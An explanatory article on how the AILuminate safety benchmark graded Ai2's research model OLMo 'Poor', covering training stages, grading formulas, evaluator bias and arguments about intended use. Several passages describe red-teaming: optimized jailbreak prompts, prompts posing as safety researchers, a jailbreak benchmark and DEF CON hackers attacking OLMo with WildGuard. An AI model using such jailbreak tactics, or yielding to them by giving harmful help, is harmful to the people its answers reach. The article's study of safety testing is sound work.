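# How safety ratings should treat open research models that have no safety tuning

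## What are open research models, safety tuning and harm grades?

OLMo 7B 0724 Instruct is a language model that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit laboratory, released in 2024 so that researchers could study how such models work. In December 2024 MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, graded it "Poor", the lowest of the five grades on AILuminate, a scale for chatbot safety. Ai2 had deliberately left safety examples out of the training and had said so in the documentation.

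An open research model is one whose developer publishes its weights, training data and code, and states that the release is for research and not a product. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run or alter the model. The graded OLMo closely fits this definition. Ai2's *Model Card for OLMo 7B July 2024 Instruct* (2024) calls it a "research artifact" for people who study the safety properties of language models or build safety tools for them. Ai2 says it added no safety filter or safety training data for this reason, and warns that some prompts will lead the model to produce harmful content.

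### From base model to deployed chatbot

A chatbot is trained in several stages. The question "Which household cleaners should I never mix?" shows what each stage adds.

Developers first train a base model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text, 2.7 trillion tokens for the July 2024 OLMo. Training adjusts the weights θ to minimize the sum of −log p_θ(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}) over all tokens. Because this objective does not specifically reward answering questions, a base model given the question about cleaners may continue as a web page would, with "How often should I descale a kettle?" and several more household questions. It may also answer, since many web pages put an answer after a question.

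Instruction tuning turns a pretrained model into one that answers requests. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the model on requests paired with good responses. Many then add direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of responses to the same request and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse one. Ai2 used both methods on the graded OLMo. When asked about bleach, a model at this stage produces a warning never to mix it with ammonia or an acid such as vinegar, because the mixture gives off toxic gas.

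Safety tuning uses the same methods on different data. The model trains on harmful requests paired with refusals or careful answers, and often on harmless requests that merely look harmful, so that it learns the difference. Safety tuning should hardly change the answer about cleaners, though it might add advice to open a window. A badly tuned model might refuse to answer because the question is about poisonous fumes.

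The deployed system comes last. An operator puts the model behind a website, gives it standing instructions, and usually filters the incoming prompt and the outgoing response. The question about cleaners passes through both filters, and the user sees the same answer as before. Ai2 notes in its documentation for OLMo 2, the successor to the graded model, that the models do not come with filtering of responses "like ChatGPT". A tester can therefore grade two different things, a bare model with no outside filter or a whole system.

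In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) sent AILuminate's 1,200 public prompts to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The provider blocked 96 of them, and the system returned nothing on another 115. They scored all 211 as safe, which lowered the unsafe rate only slightly, from 3.0% of answered prompts to 2.5% of all prompts.

They also ran twelve checkpoints (saved versions of a model from different points in its training) of Ai2's Olmo 3 7B through the same prompts. Olmo 3 is the generation after OLMo 2, and its tuning does include safety data. A selection of the results:

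| Olmo 3 7B checkpoint | Unsafe answers | Unofficial grade |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 35.4% | Poor |
| Instruct, after SFT | 4.8% | Very Good |
| Instruct, after DPO | 8.9% | Very Good |
| Instruct, final | 9.8% | Good |
| Think, final | 15.3% | Fair |
| RL-Zero, instruction following | 13.9% | Good |
| RL-Zero, general | 59.3% | Poor |

The Instruct branch answers directly, while the Think branch writes out its reasoning first. Ai2 trained the RL-Zero models by reinforcement learning straight from the base model, skipping SFT and DPO, so that researchers could study how the original training data affects reinforcement learning. Safety grades within this one family range from "Poor" to "Very Good", depending on the checkpoint. The safest Instruct checkpoint is an intermediate one, and later training stages reversed part of the safety gain.

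The base model's 35.4% needs careful reading because the judge marked an answer unsafe only if it gave substantive help with the harmful request, so rambling or off-topic text counted as safe. This probably explains why the general RL-Zero model, which had become better at doing what people ask, did worse than the base model it came from. The grades are also rough, because one AI judge produced the percentages and another produced the counts behind the grades. That is how 13.9% can earn "Good" in a table where 15.3% earns "Fair". Neither is an official AILuminate result.

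Even without safety tuning, later training changes how a base model behaves. On ToxiGen, a test for toxic statements about minority groups, Ai2 measured 85.2% toxic output from the July 2024 base model, 0.1% after SFT and 1.7% for the Instruct version that later got the "Poor" grade. Training on ordinary helpful answers removed nearly all of this toxic output, but it did not teach the model to refuse harmful requests, which is what AILuminate mostly tests.

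### Open weights and full openness

"Open" models differ in how much their developers release. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen, and run or modify them, but the developer may still keep the training data and code private. *Instella* (2025), a report on a small open model from the chip maker AMD, says this prevents outsiders from reproducing the model and makes it hard to check whether test questions leaked into its training data. A fully open release adds the data, the code and usually the intermediate checkpoints. For OLMo 2, for example, Ai2's *OLMo* repository provides the training configurations, the training data files and a checkpoint at least every 1,000 training steps.

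In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) call this sequence the "model flow" and argue that a release should include all of it, not just the final model. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), the Swiss team behind Apertus, go further and list five axes of openness: weights, data, code, recipes and values, where "values" means a published charter for how the model should behave. Some developers call a model open source when they have released only its weights, a practice known as "open-washing" (*Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, 2026).

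Fully open models are less common than open-weight ones. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), an audit of 41 base-model releases, classed 27 as open-weight and 14 as open source or reproducible. The auditors chose which releases to include, so the ratio is only a rough guide to the field.

Of the fully open families, Ai2's has changed its treatment of safety the most. The graded model of July 2024 had no safety data. Ai2 describes the OLMo 2 models of November 2024 as having "limited safety training" and intends them for research and education. Even this limited training made a large difference on Ai2's own safety tests, where a higher score is safer. The 7B Instruct model scored 80.6, compared with 49.3 for the April 2024 version. For Olmo 3, in late 2025, Ettinger and colleagues included about 90,000 safety prompts in the supervised tuning data for the 7B Think model, roughly 4% of the dataset.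 GeekWire reported at the launch that Ai2 had presented earlier versions mainly as scientific tools but was now promoting Olmo 3 for real-world use, including commercial applications. By the definition above, Olmo 3 is fully open but no longer purely a research model.

Ai2 still releases models without safety tuning. On 30 November 2026 it published Olmicro, five base models of 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), with 1,707 intermediate checkpoints. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* presents the suite as a successor in spirit to Pythia, another set of base models with no safety tuning, which the research group EleutherAI released in 2023. Researchers have used Pythia widely to study how models memorize text and gain abilities, but it is now dated, and its largest model scores around chance on MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test of knowledge.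 Ai2 also released Olmo Hybrid, which has a different internal architecture, between Olmo 3 and Olmicro. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) acknowledges that the team had not yet studied how the new architecture affects safety.

Apertus comes from ETH Zürich, EPFL and the Swiss national supercomputing centre. Version 1.5 (October 2026) comes in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Both models receive preference training, and the smaller one also has a separate stage of training towards the charter. Xu and colleagues report safety benchmarks and manual pre-release tests on subjects such as weapons and hacking. Anyone who downloads the models must first accept an acceptable-use policy. Other fully open families include Stanford's Marin, LLM360's K2-V2 and AMD's Instella-MoE. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) promises checkpoints from every major stage, from pre-training to reinforcement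 learning.

Because developers publish every stage, even a fully open family with careful safety tuning puts untuned models into circulation. Apertus 1.5 has a tuned final version, but its developers also offer the base model and the checkpoints in between under the same licence and policy. Ai2 likewise offers Olmo 3 Base alongside Olmo 3 Instruct, and warns that users can easily prompt its base models into producing harmful content. A grade can therefore describe only one checkpoint in one configuration, not the whole family.

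### Three things a rating can measure

AILuminate rates an AI system's responses to prompts that invite dangerous, illegal or undesirable answers. Testers send the prompts, an automatic evaluator decides which responses break the rules, and the share of violations determines a harm grade from "Poor" to "Excellent". In *AILUMINATE*, Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) set out twelve categories of hazard, from violent crime and indiscriminate weapons to defamation and unqualified medical advice. They designed the top-level grade for non-experts and the breakdown by category for specialists.

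A capability evaluation measures what a model could do for someone who got past its refusals, or what it could do on its own. WMDP, a simple example, is a multiple-choice test of knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security that could help an attacker. A model that refuses every request for such help may still choose the right answers. Ettinger and colleagues include both WMDP and refusal tests in their safety tests for Olmo 3, although the two measure different things. The largest laboratories also run much more demanding tests than multiple choice. Anthropic tests whether its Claude models can carry out AI research and development autonomously, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) calls those evaluations "solid".

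Tests of responses and tests of capabilities can rank models in opposite orders. A small model without safety tuning may comply with every request but have little knowledge that is useful to a criminal. It would get a worse harm grade than a large, well-tuned model that has much more of this knowledge but refuses to share it, even though the large model would get the more worrying capability score.

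The *AI Safety Index* rates companies' conduct. For the Summer 2026 edition, seven experts reviewed nine companies, not including Ai2, on 37 indicators in six domains. They gave each company a letter grade in each domain, and the institute averaged the grades. The evidence includes safety frameworks, whistleblower policies and outside testing. Anthropic came first, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Benchmark results are a small part of the assessment, though one recommendation to Mistral is to improve its weak ones.

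AI ratings can also measure things that have little to do with harm. In November 2026, Olmo 3 received the highest Ethical AI rating from Nextcloud, a maker of open-source collaboration software. Ai2's *How Olmo 3 earned the highest ethical rating from Nextcloud* attributes the rating to the model's full openness. A buyer who saw that rating beside a "Poor" for an older Olmo model could easily assume that the two measure the same thing and contradict each other.

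### Hazard, harm and risk

Ghosh and colleagues follow the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) in distinguishing between hazard, harm and risk, which people use interchangeably in everyday speech. A hazard is a potential source of harm, harm is the injury or loss itself, and risk combines the probability of an event with the severity of its consequences. For example, instructions for bank fraud on a screen are a hazard, and the emptied account is a harm. The risk depends on how likely the instructions are to lead to a theft and how much money would be stolen.

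AILuminate counts hazards, and the paper says its taxonomy "was not developed for assessing the risk of actual harm". Its wording is less careful elsewhere. The project's full name is the AI Risk and Reliability Benchmark, and the executive summary says to treat results as system-level measurements of "risk and reliability". A non-expert who sees only the grade has little reason to suspect that it reflects a count of hazards rather than the risk of actual harm.

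For each kind of harmful request i, let q_i be how often people send it, v_i the chance that the system gives a hazardous response, a_i the chance that harm then follows, and s_i the severity of that harm. The expected harm is the sum of q_i × v_i × a_i × s_i over all kinds of request. A benchmark that counts hazardous responses estimates only v, averaged over prompts that its makers chose.

Suppose a research model gives hazardous responses to 40% of harmful requests and receives 100 such requests a month, which makes 40 hazardous responses. A popular chatbot does so for only 1%, but receives a million, which makes 10,000. The chatbot produces 250 times as many hazardous responses despite its much lower rate. Whether it also causes more harm depends on a and s, which vary enormously between categories. AILuminate counts financial advice without a disclaimer as one violation, the same as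 help with building a chemical weapon. The advice counts even if it is sound, because annotators do not check its accuracy.

The term v still matters because, with the other terms held fixed, a model that complies more often is more dangerous. The developer of an open model also can't easily estimate the other terms, since people run the downloaded weights on their own machines, where nobody counts the requests. The sum also leaves out what the same people could have found without the model. That comparison, the marginal risk of a release, needs its own evidence, although AILuminate's guidance makes a small allowance for it, in that annotators generally accept generic, high-level information that a search engine would return.

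## How did a research model come to be graded "Poor"?

MLCommons launched AILuminate on 4 December 2024, as AIwire reported in *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024). The first results covered 15 entries from seven developers. Six were companies that build AI into products: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The seventh was Ai2, whose OLMo was the only entry graded "Poor". This result is not very surprising given how the test works and why MLCommons included OLMo.

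### The prompts

AILuminate tests general-purpose chatbots. A tester sends one prompt, collects one response and moves on, so the grade covers nothing that develops over a longer conversation. The prompts fall into twelve hazard categories, which Ghosh and colleagues sort into three groups:

| Group | Categories |
|---|---|
| Physical | Violent crimes; sex-related crimes; child sexual exploitation; suicide and self-harm; indiscriminate weapons |
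| Nonphysical | Nonviolent crimes; intellectual property; defamation; hate; privacy |
| Contextual | Sexual content; specialized advice (medical, legal, financial, electoral) |

Contextual hazards are harmful in some settings and harmless in others. Erotic text, for example, is inappropriate in a homework helper for children but expected in some adult services, so an organization that applies the standard to its own product may leave that category out. For an official grade, however, MLCommons requires every system to answer all the prompts, because it calibrated the scoring to the full set. The two contextual categories therefore make up a sixth of every official grade.

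The official test has 12,000 prompts, 1,000 for each category, and MLCommons keeps them secret so that developers can't train on them. A practice set of another 12,000 comes from the same pool, and a tenth of it is public. (Those are the 1,200 prompts that Latif and colleagues sent to Olmo 3.)

Half the prompts imitate a naive user, who simply asks for the harmful thing. The other half imitate a knowledgeable user, who has a rough idea of how chatbots decide what to refuse and adds a misleading context, such as a claim to be an AI safety researcher. None imitate an expert who studies a model's replies and adjusts the attack. An expert would get many more violations out of the same models. In an exploratory study that Ghosh and colleagues describe, the company PRISM Eval optimized its prompts and raised their success rate from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps.

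Three contractors supplied the prompts, none of which came from real chatbot logs. Fifteen volunteers each checked the realism of 30 to 50 prompts, in four languages, or at most 750 in total. MLCommons says it did not compare its prompts with those people send to a system in use. Real requests aren't spread evenly across twelve categories, so the share of violations on this test may be far from the share a chatbot would produce in public.

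### The evaluator

An automatic evaluator judges each response, not the prompt, against a written standard. A model may describe violent crimes when asked about them, and it violates the standard only if it enables, encourages or endorses them. A character in a story may urge an accomplice to rob a bank. So a model can pass without refusing, as long as it gives only general information that would not help anyone commit the crime.

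MLCommons judges the responses with an ensemble of language models. Human judgment is usually more accurate, but judging 12,000 responses per system by hand is too much work, and human verdicts are hard to repeat. Some of the models are open safety classifiers that MLCommons trained further for this task, and others are general models instructed to look for violations. The training data came from responses that several AI systems gave to practice prompts. Three people labelled each response, and the majority decided.

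Each evaluator estimates a probability p that a response is safe and 1 − p that it is unsafe. Its uncertainty is the entropy

H = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p).

With natural logarithms, an evaluator that is 99% sure has H = 0.06, and one that is 60% sure has H = 0.67. MLCommons can move a threshold on H to change how the evaluator treats doubtful cases, which reduces either missed violations or false alarms but increases the other. It chose to miss as few violations as possible, even though this meant more false alarms.

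MLCommons does not disclose which models make up its evaluator, what data it trained them on or how it combines their verdicts. This secrecy keeps developers from installing the evaluator as a filter, blocking everything it flags and getting a perfect score without having a perfectly safe system. But it also makes results hard to check. Developers receive a grade report, but MLCommons will not show them which official prompts their model failed, so Ai2 could not find out which of OLMo's answers had counted against it.

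### From violations to a grade

The score S is the percentage of responses that the evaluator marks as violating:

S = (unsafe responses / total responses) × 100%

Except at the very top of the scale, the grade depends on how this score compares with that of a reference system:

S* = S / S(reference)

MLCommons takes the tested systems that have relatively open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters, finds the two with the fewest violations, and uses the worse of their scores as the reference. For example, if those two scores were 1.4% and 2% (invented numbers), the reference would be 2%. The last two columns of the table show how many of the 12,000 responses can violate the standard at each grade, first with a 2% reference and then with a 1% reference.

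| Grade | Rule | Violations, reference 2% | Violations, reference 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | S ≤ 0.1% | 0–12 | 0–12 |
| Very Good | S* ≤ 0.5 | 13–120 | 13–60 |
| Good | 0.5 < S* < 1.5 | 121–359 | 61–179 |
| Fair | 1.5 ≤ S* < 3 | 360–719 | 180–359 |
| Poor | S* ≥ 3 | 720 or more | 360 or more |

With a reference of 2%, a model is graded "Poor" if at least 6% of its responses, or 720, are violations. A model with 480 violations (4%) has S* = 2 and is graded "Fair".

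Now suppose that two companies release small open models that score 0.8% and 1%. These become the two best, so the reference drops to 1% and "Poor" begins at 3%. The model with 480 violations now has S* = 4 and falls from "Fair" to "Poor", although its answers haven't changed. If only the 0.8% model had been released, the two best scores would have been 0.8% and 1.4%, the reference would have been 1.4%, and the model with 480 violations would have barely stayed at "Fair".

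Ghosh and colleagues intend this, and they expect the reference to improve over time and raise the standard for everyone. MLCommons ties each score to a version of the benchmark, so an old grade does not drop by itself, but developers who cite results from a retired version must call them obsolete. A company can improve its chatbot before the next version, but a research checkpoint that is kept fixed so that others can reproduce results can only get the same grade or a lower one.

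Only small open models count toward the reference, so large commercial systems don't affect it, however safe they become. The second-best small open model is the reference, so its S* is exactly 1 and it always gets at least a "Good".

MLCommons's FAQ describes "Good" as "a competitive level of safety" for a chatbot in one answer and as "the minimum acceptable level of safety" in another. By the second description, a "Fair" model is unacceptable. The formula doesn't support that reading, because S* only compares models with each other and isn't based on how many violations people should tolerate.

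"Poor" also covers a very wide range, from 6% to 100% with the 2% reference, and a model could receive it because of one category alone. A model that left out the disclaimer in 720 of its 1,000 responses on medical, legal, financial and electoral matters, and broke no other rule, would get the same overall grade as one that gave out bomb recipes on request. A reader could tell them apart only by their separate grades for each hazard. A system that refused every request would be graded "Excellent", because AILuminate does not measure usefulness. MLCommons acknowledges this possibility but considers such systems outliers.

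### Mistakes by the evaluator

Ghosh and colleagues believe that the evaluator is currently the greatest source of error, ahead of the choice of prompts and the randomness of the models' responses. It flags many harmless responses, which is expected because MLCommons tuned it to miss very few harmful ones. They argue that this affects the grades much less than the raw scores, since the reference models' scores have the same bias.

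The bias doesn't cancel exactly, though. If a reference model has 120 real violations and another model has 240, S* should be 2 and the second model's grade should be "Fair". But if the evaluator catches every violation and also flags 2% of the harmless responses, the counts rise to 358 and 475, S* falls to 1.3, and the grade becomes "Good". Equal false alarm rates move all ratios closer to 1, which makes a model that is worse than the reference look better than it is.

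The evaluator may well flag harmless responses at different rates for the two models. A model with safety tuning refuses many of these prompts briefly, and a short refusal is hard to mistake for a violation. A model without it tends to engage with the request, and an evaluator can more easily misjudge an answer that stays just inside the rules. If the evaluator flags 1% of the reference model's harmless responses and 5% of the other model's, the counts become 239 and 828, S* is 3.5, and the same "Fair" model is graded "Poor".

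It is hard to know which effect was stronger for OLMo. Ghosh and colleagues warn that the error band widens as violations increase and can span more than one grade. Still, false alarms probably don't explain OLMo's result. Ai2 had not trained the model to handle such prompts, and when Latif and colleagues tested the base version of Olmo 3 with other judges, it was also graded "Poor".

### The December 2024 results

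The English results in MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* are mainly of historical interest now, since newer models have replaced most of the ones in it:

| Grade | Entries |
|---|---|
| Excellent | None |
| Very Good | Claude 3.5 Haiku; Claude 3.5 Sonnet; Gemma 2 9B; Phi 3.5 MoE |
| Good | Gemini 1.5 Pro; GPT-4o; GPT-4o mini; Llama 3.1 405B; Llama 3.1 8B; Phi 3.5 Mini; Ministral 8B with output moderation; Mistral Large with output moderation |
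| Fair | Ministral 8B; Mistral Large |
| Poor | OLMo 7B 0724 Instruct |

The grades alone are enough to roughly compare OLMo with Google's Gemma 2 9B, another open-weight model of about the same size. Gemma had at most half the reference's share of violations, and OLMo had at least three times the reference's share, so by AILuminate's count OLMo broke the rules at least six times as often as Gemma.

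MLCommons chose most of the entries based on public interest in the vendor. These included Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, as well as Mistral, because MLCommons was planning a French version. Companies that sponsored the work could also ask for a place. By contrast, Ghosh and colleagues wrote in 2025 that MLCommons used OLMo "as a control" because it comes from a "high-trust nonprofit organization", has open training data and is "older and less safety optimized".

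A control of this type is a sample that the testers expect to do badly. If every entry had earned "Good" or better, a sceptic could have asked whether the test could catch anything. A low grade for a model without safety tuning is good evidence that the test can pick out such models, but little evidence of how hard the test is for other models. Ghosh and colleagues therefore seem to put it the wrong way when they write that OLMo "demonstrates the benchmark's difficulty".

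"Less safety optimized" is also an understatement, since Ai2 had used no safety training data. "Older" describes the training data, most of it from February and March 2023, better than it describes Ai2's version of the model, which dates from July 2024, the same month Meta released Llama 3.1.

The results page did not explain any of this to visitors. MLCommons introduced the entries as systems "from leading vendors", and OLMo's row had no label marking it as a control or a model without safety tuning. A nontechnical reader who used the grade to decide whether to buy a system, one of the uses that Ghosh and colleagues intend, would naturally have taken OLMo for a product whose makers had tried and failed to make it safe.

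OLMo's low rate of toxic output on ToxiGen, which Ai2 considered good relative to similar models, could not have helped its grade much. In AILuminate, demeaning statements about groups of people fall mostly under the hate category, which has 1,000 of the 12,000 prompts. Even a perfect record on those prompts could lower the overall share of violations by at most 8.3 percentage points.

### Bare models and whole systems

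Both Mistral models appear twice in the table. MLCommons first tested them through Mistral's API, which lets other programs use a model on the company's servers, and both got "Fair". It then followed Mistral's instructions for adding output moderation, which checks each response before the user sees it, and the same models got "Good". The size of the improvement is unknown, since a one-grade rise can come from a large or tiny drop in violations. With a 2% reference, a drop from 360 violations to 359 would be enough.

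MLCommons defines a system under test as the complete, fixed setup between prompt and response, including any filters, standing instructions and settings such as temperature, which controls how random the output is. Any change that affects the responses creates a new system under test, so Ministral with the moderation step and Ministral without it count as different systems. The "Fair" grade is therefore the relevant one for someone who installs Ministral without that step.

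An early version of the MLCommons results page distinguished between a standalone model, an API, an API with options, and a "recipe", meaning a model set up with other safeguards according to the developer's instructions. OLMo ran as a standalone model. It could hardly have had a recipe, since Ai2 advised developers to consider safeguards "when appropriate" but named no particular filter. Ai2 had released one earlier in 2024, though. This was WildGuard, a model that flags harmful prompts and responses, which Ghosh and colleagues considered for AILuminate's own evaluator. OLMo with WildGuard attached would have been a different system under test and would probably have received a better grade.

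MLCommons later simplified the labels to "AI Systems" and "Bare Models" on its French results page. Mistral Large with output moderation is in the first group, and Gemma 2 9B and Phi 3.5 Mini are in the second. This split makes the Mistral results easier to understand, but it would not have helped OLMo much, because Gemma 2 9B was also tested bare and got "Very Good" in English. OLMo and Gemma got different grades because of how their developers had trained them, which neither set of labels shows.

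The French grades also show how much a grade depends on the comparison group. Gemma 2 9B got "Good" in French, one step lower than in English, while Mistral Large with moderation went up a step to "Very Good". The prompts and reference scores differ between the two languages, so Gemma's lower grade doesn't mean that it behaves worse in French. MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* allow comparisons only between results from the same version and language. A citation of a grade also needs the language, the version, the exact system and the date it was looked up.

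The same guidelines forbid anyone from publishing unofficial results from any part of the benchmark. This is hard to reconcile with MLCommons' licence for the public prompts, which lets people reuse them freely. A researcher who suspected a mistake in OLMo's grade could run the practice test but would not be allowed to publish the result.

### Who gets a grade

Some developers have stayed out of the results. The French page and a Chinese one both list three systems that met the requirements for inclusion but have no grade: a preview of xAI's Grok-3, Tencent's Hunyuan-TurboS and NVIDIA's Llama 3.3 Nemotron Super. MLCommons says the providers had either prohibited benchmarking or asked it to omit their results, but it doesn't specify which provider did which. NVIDIA's case is a little odd, because the AILuminate paper's first author works there.

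If a provider can ask for its result to be omitted after seeing the score, the lowest grades may be missing from the public tables, which would make a lone "Poor" look more exceptional than it is. There is no evidence that any of these three systems did badly, but their absence makes the bottom of the table hard to interpret. Developers of open research models are also less able to refuse testing. Ai2 released OLMo under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone run the model for any purpose, including a benchmark. Ai2 could ask MLCommons to leave out a result but could not use the licence to forbid the test.

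In 2025 MLCommons announced a benchmarking policy that defines which systems it will include. Developers get notice and a practice test. MLCommons wants to cover as many of the language models "on the market" as possible and to keep up with new versions. The policy came too late for OLMo's first grade. With notice, a developer like Ai2 could at least point out that its model is for research, or suggest a filter to go with it. It is less clear whether such a model is on the market at all, and the validity of a product grade depends partly on that.

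### Results since then

In September 2025, OLMo was still the only system rated "Poor" in the English table. It does not appear on the French page. The Chinese results come from a trial version and cover 15 anonymous systems, 13 of them bare models. Three systems got "Very Good", ten "Good" and two "Fair".

As of June 2026, MLCommons still described the general safety test as version 1.0. Most of its newer work has gone into related tests, and MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* counts 109 models benchmarked across the whole family of tests. One of the newer tests covers jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* gives results for 39 unnamed systems. Jailbreaks lowered the grades of 35 of them, and five fell from "Good" straight to "Poor". *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of the AI Index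 from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), reports that several frontier models earned "Good" or "Very Good" in normal use and that every model did worse under attack.

The jailbreak results also include the actual cut-offs of 7.7%, 23.1% and 46.3%. These should equal 0.5, 1.5 and 3 times the reference score, so the reference must be about 15.4%. On that scale, a system is "Poor" only if nearly half of its responses break the rules. With the invented reference of 2%, the line was 6%. A reader who sees only the word "Poor" cannot tell whether a given model's rate is closer to 6% or 46%.

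It is unclear whether MLCommons still grades models without safety tuning. For benchmarks under development, it focuses on open-weight models and removes their names, so the 39 could include several models without safety tuning, or none. OLMo is the only open research model among those it has graded by name in English and French.

Other organizations have started to publish similar ratings. On 1 December 2026 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis introduced a safety index that combines four public tests with one of its own, which checks whether refusals hold up under common attacks. Unlike AILuminate, the index also gives credit for answering harmless requests (Artificial Analysis, *Toward a safer future*, 2026). A chatbot that refused everything would be rated "Excellent" on AILuminate but should do badly on the new index. A model like OLMo would probably score low on refusing harmful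 requests and high on answering harmless ones.

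## Can a grade made for products be valid for a research model?

A "Poor" grade can be based on an accurate count of hazardous answers and still mislead readers. A score is valid if it supports the conclusions people draw from it. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of a model that passes 430 of 500 questions. Anyone who concludes that this model is good at reasoning assumes that it would also do well on questions with other wording, in other formats and in real use. A longer test would measure the pass rate more precisely but would not justify that assumption.

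*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) divides such a conclusion into data, a claim and a warrant, which is the reason for thinking that the data support the claim. For OLMo, the data are its judged responses to AILuminate's prompts. The warrant for the claim "this model gives harmful answers far more often than most chatbots" can be little more than that the evaluator is competent. The claim "Ai2 should not have released this model" needs a much stronger warrant, since it also depends on who uses OLMo, what they could do without it and what researchers learn from it.

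In *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) call a benchmark reliable if it can inform real-world decisions "in a stated operating context". They scored 26 benchmarks, including AILuminate, and found that each carried a significant risk of misleading its users in at least one way. Many benchmarks exist to help researchers compare methods, yet companies report them for commercial products. MLCommons, by contrast, built AILuminate for decisions about products and then applied it to a research model.

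### Release, buy or permit

Ghosh and colleagues say the top-level grade should support decisions such as whether to release a system, buy it or permit its use. *EvalSafetyGap*, a 2026 survey of evaluation failures, recommends that benchmark authors name the decision a score is for, and AILuminate does so. But these decisions are different when the system is OLMo.

Ai2 decided to release the model five months before the grade appeared, already knowing that the model had no safety training. A company about to launch a chatbot could base its decision largely on the grade, because the public will receive the kind of answers that the test counted, and competitors' grades show that a safer product is feasible. A laboratory that publishes a model for science has to weigh the scientific benefit against the marginal risk, but the grade doesn't measure either of them.

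OLMo is free to download, and a company might choose it as the basis for a customer-service chatbot. The grade is useful in that case because it shows that the model on its own will answer many harmful requests. Most companies would then add a filter or more training, and the resulting system would need its own grade.

Whether the grade helps in deciding what to permit depends on who is deciding. A school deciding whether pupils may chat with OLMo is in much the same position as the company. A university deciding whether a research group may run the model on its own computers is in a different position, because AILuminate's prompts imitate malicious or vulnerable users, whereas the group is a few specialists who know what they have installed. A government deciding whether to allow such models to be published would again need to know the marginal risk.

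Researchers also have to choose which model to study, a decision that Ghosh and colleagues don't mention. The grade can mislead them, because someone who wants to measure what safety tuning adds may need a model that has had none.

### The argument from intended use

The main argument against grading OLMo is that a system can only fail at something it was meant to do. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) defines a flaw as "unexpected model behavior that is outside of the defined intent and scope" of a model's design. Intent covers the model's purpose, expected users and expected performance. Scope covers what the model is and isn't designed to do, and its known limitations.

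A spam filter shows why Cattell and colleagues want such a definition. Users expect the filter to miss a message now and then, so one missed message is an ordinary error, but a simple method for getting any message past it is a flaw. The same behaviour can be a flaw in one model and not in another. The French company Mistral released a base model for other developers to build into larger systems, and Cattell and colleagues think this intent excludes many of the problems people could otherwise report. One of their sample scope statements describes "an LLM with no protections".

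In *The Missing Section of LLM Model Cards*, McGregor, Anoke and Judd (2024) applied the definition to large language models and argued that they "cannot be flawed", because their model cards (the documents that describe a model to its users) list properties without stating an intent or scope. Each user has to decide what the model is for, and if it fails at that task, it hasn't contradicted any published claim. They meant this as a criticism of the model cards and wanted developers to add a statement of intent and scope.

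OLMo's case is a little different because Ai2's model card states a research purpose and warns of harmful output. OLMo can therefore have flaws, but its harmful answers aren't among them, since they are neither unexpected nor outside the stated scope. A flaw in a research model would be something like a published dataset that differs from the one Ai2 trained on, which could ruin other people's experiments. AILuminate doesn't test for flaws like this.

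The weakness of this argument is that it lets developers choose the standard their models are judged by. A company could write "for research only" in the documentation of an ordinary chatbot and declare every bad answer within scope. Cattell and colleagues propose two safeguards that would help. An independent panel would settle disputes between developers and the people who report flaws. A "Common Use" clause would add a use to the model's scope once enough people had adopted it, even if the developer hadn't intended it. They suggest a threshold based on the share of users or the number of deployments but don't give a figure. Under such a clause, Ai2's research label would protect OLMo only while few people ran it as a public chatbot.

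*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system for reporting AI flaws, uses a newer and broader definition of a flaw. It covers anything that allows the violation of "an explicit or implicit policy" on safety, security or other undesirable effects. Most people expect a chatbot not to explain how to build a bomb, and that expectation could well be an implicit policy. If so, OLMo has a flaw whatever is in its model card. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, co-wrote both definitions, so the change partly reflects a development within one group of researchers. The broader definition also suits the new system and does little harm there, because the system collects reports of all kinds and passes them on to people who examine them. A public grade reaches its readers without that examination, so the narrower definition seems fairer for grading.

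### OLMo at DEF CON

In August 2024, four months before the "Poor" grade, Ai2 let hackers test OLMo against a written statement of its purpose at Generative Red Team 2, an event at the DEF CON hacking conference in Las Vegas. McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues (2024) describe the event in *To Err is AI*. Several of them sat on the panel that judged the hackers' reports, so it is an insiders' account.

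The organizers wrote a new model card for the event and deliberately included claims that the system couldn't meet. According to the card, OLMo supported all common uses of a language model, and WildGuard, Ai2's filter, blocked the harmful ones. Participants sent prompts to the combined system and wrote reports arguing that its behaviour contradicted the card. In two days, 495 people produced 200 reports, and the panel paid $7,400 of the $10,000 in prize money.

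The panel graded each report on three criteria set out in AI Village's *Rubric*: whether it showed a violation of the model card, whether it covered behaviour that published evaluations had not tested, and whether its set of prompts was soundly built. The panel sent most submissions back at the first stage, usually because the hacker had found a single example of a known weakness rather than a systematic failure.

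This frustrated people who were used to hunting for software bugs, where one successful break-in is enough to prove a flaw. The panel responded by offering $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for a systematic failure. Participants then submitted many jailbreaks, and by the end of the first day the panel had stopped paying the $50 prize for them. One security engineer who had started with single jailbreaks learned to demonstrate general failures and won $2,350.

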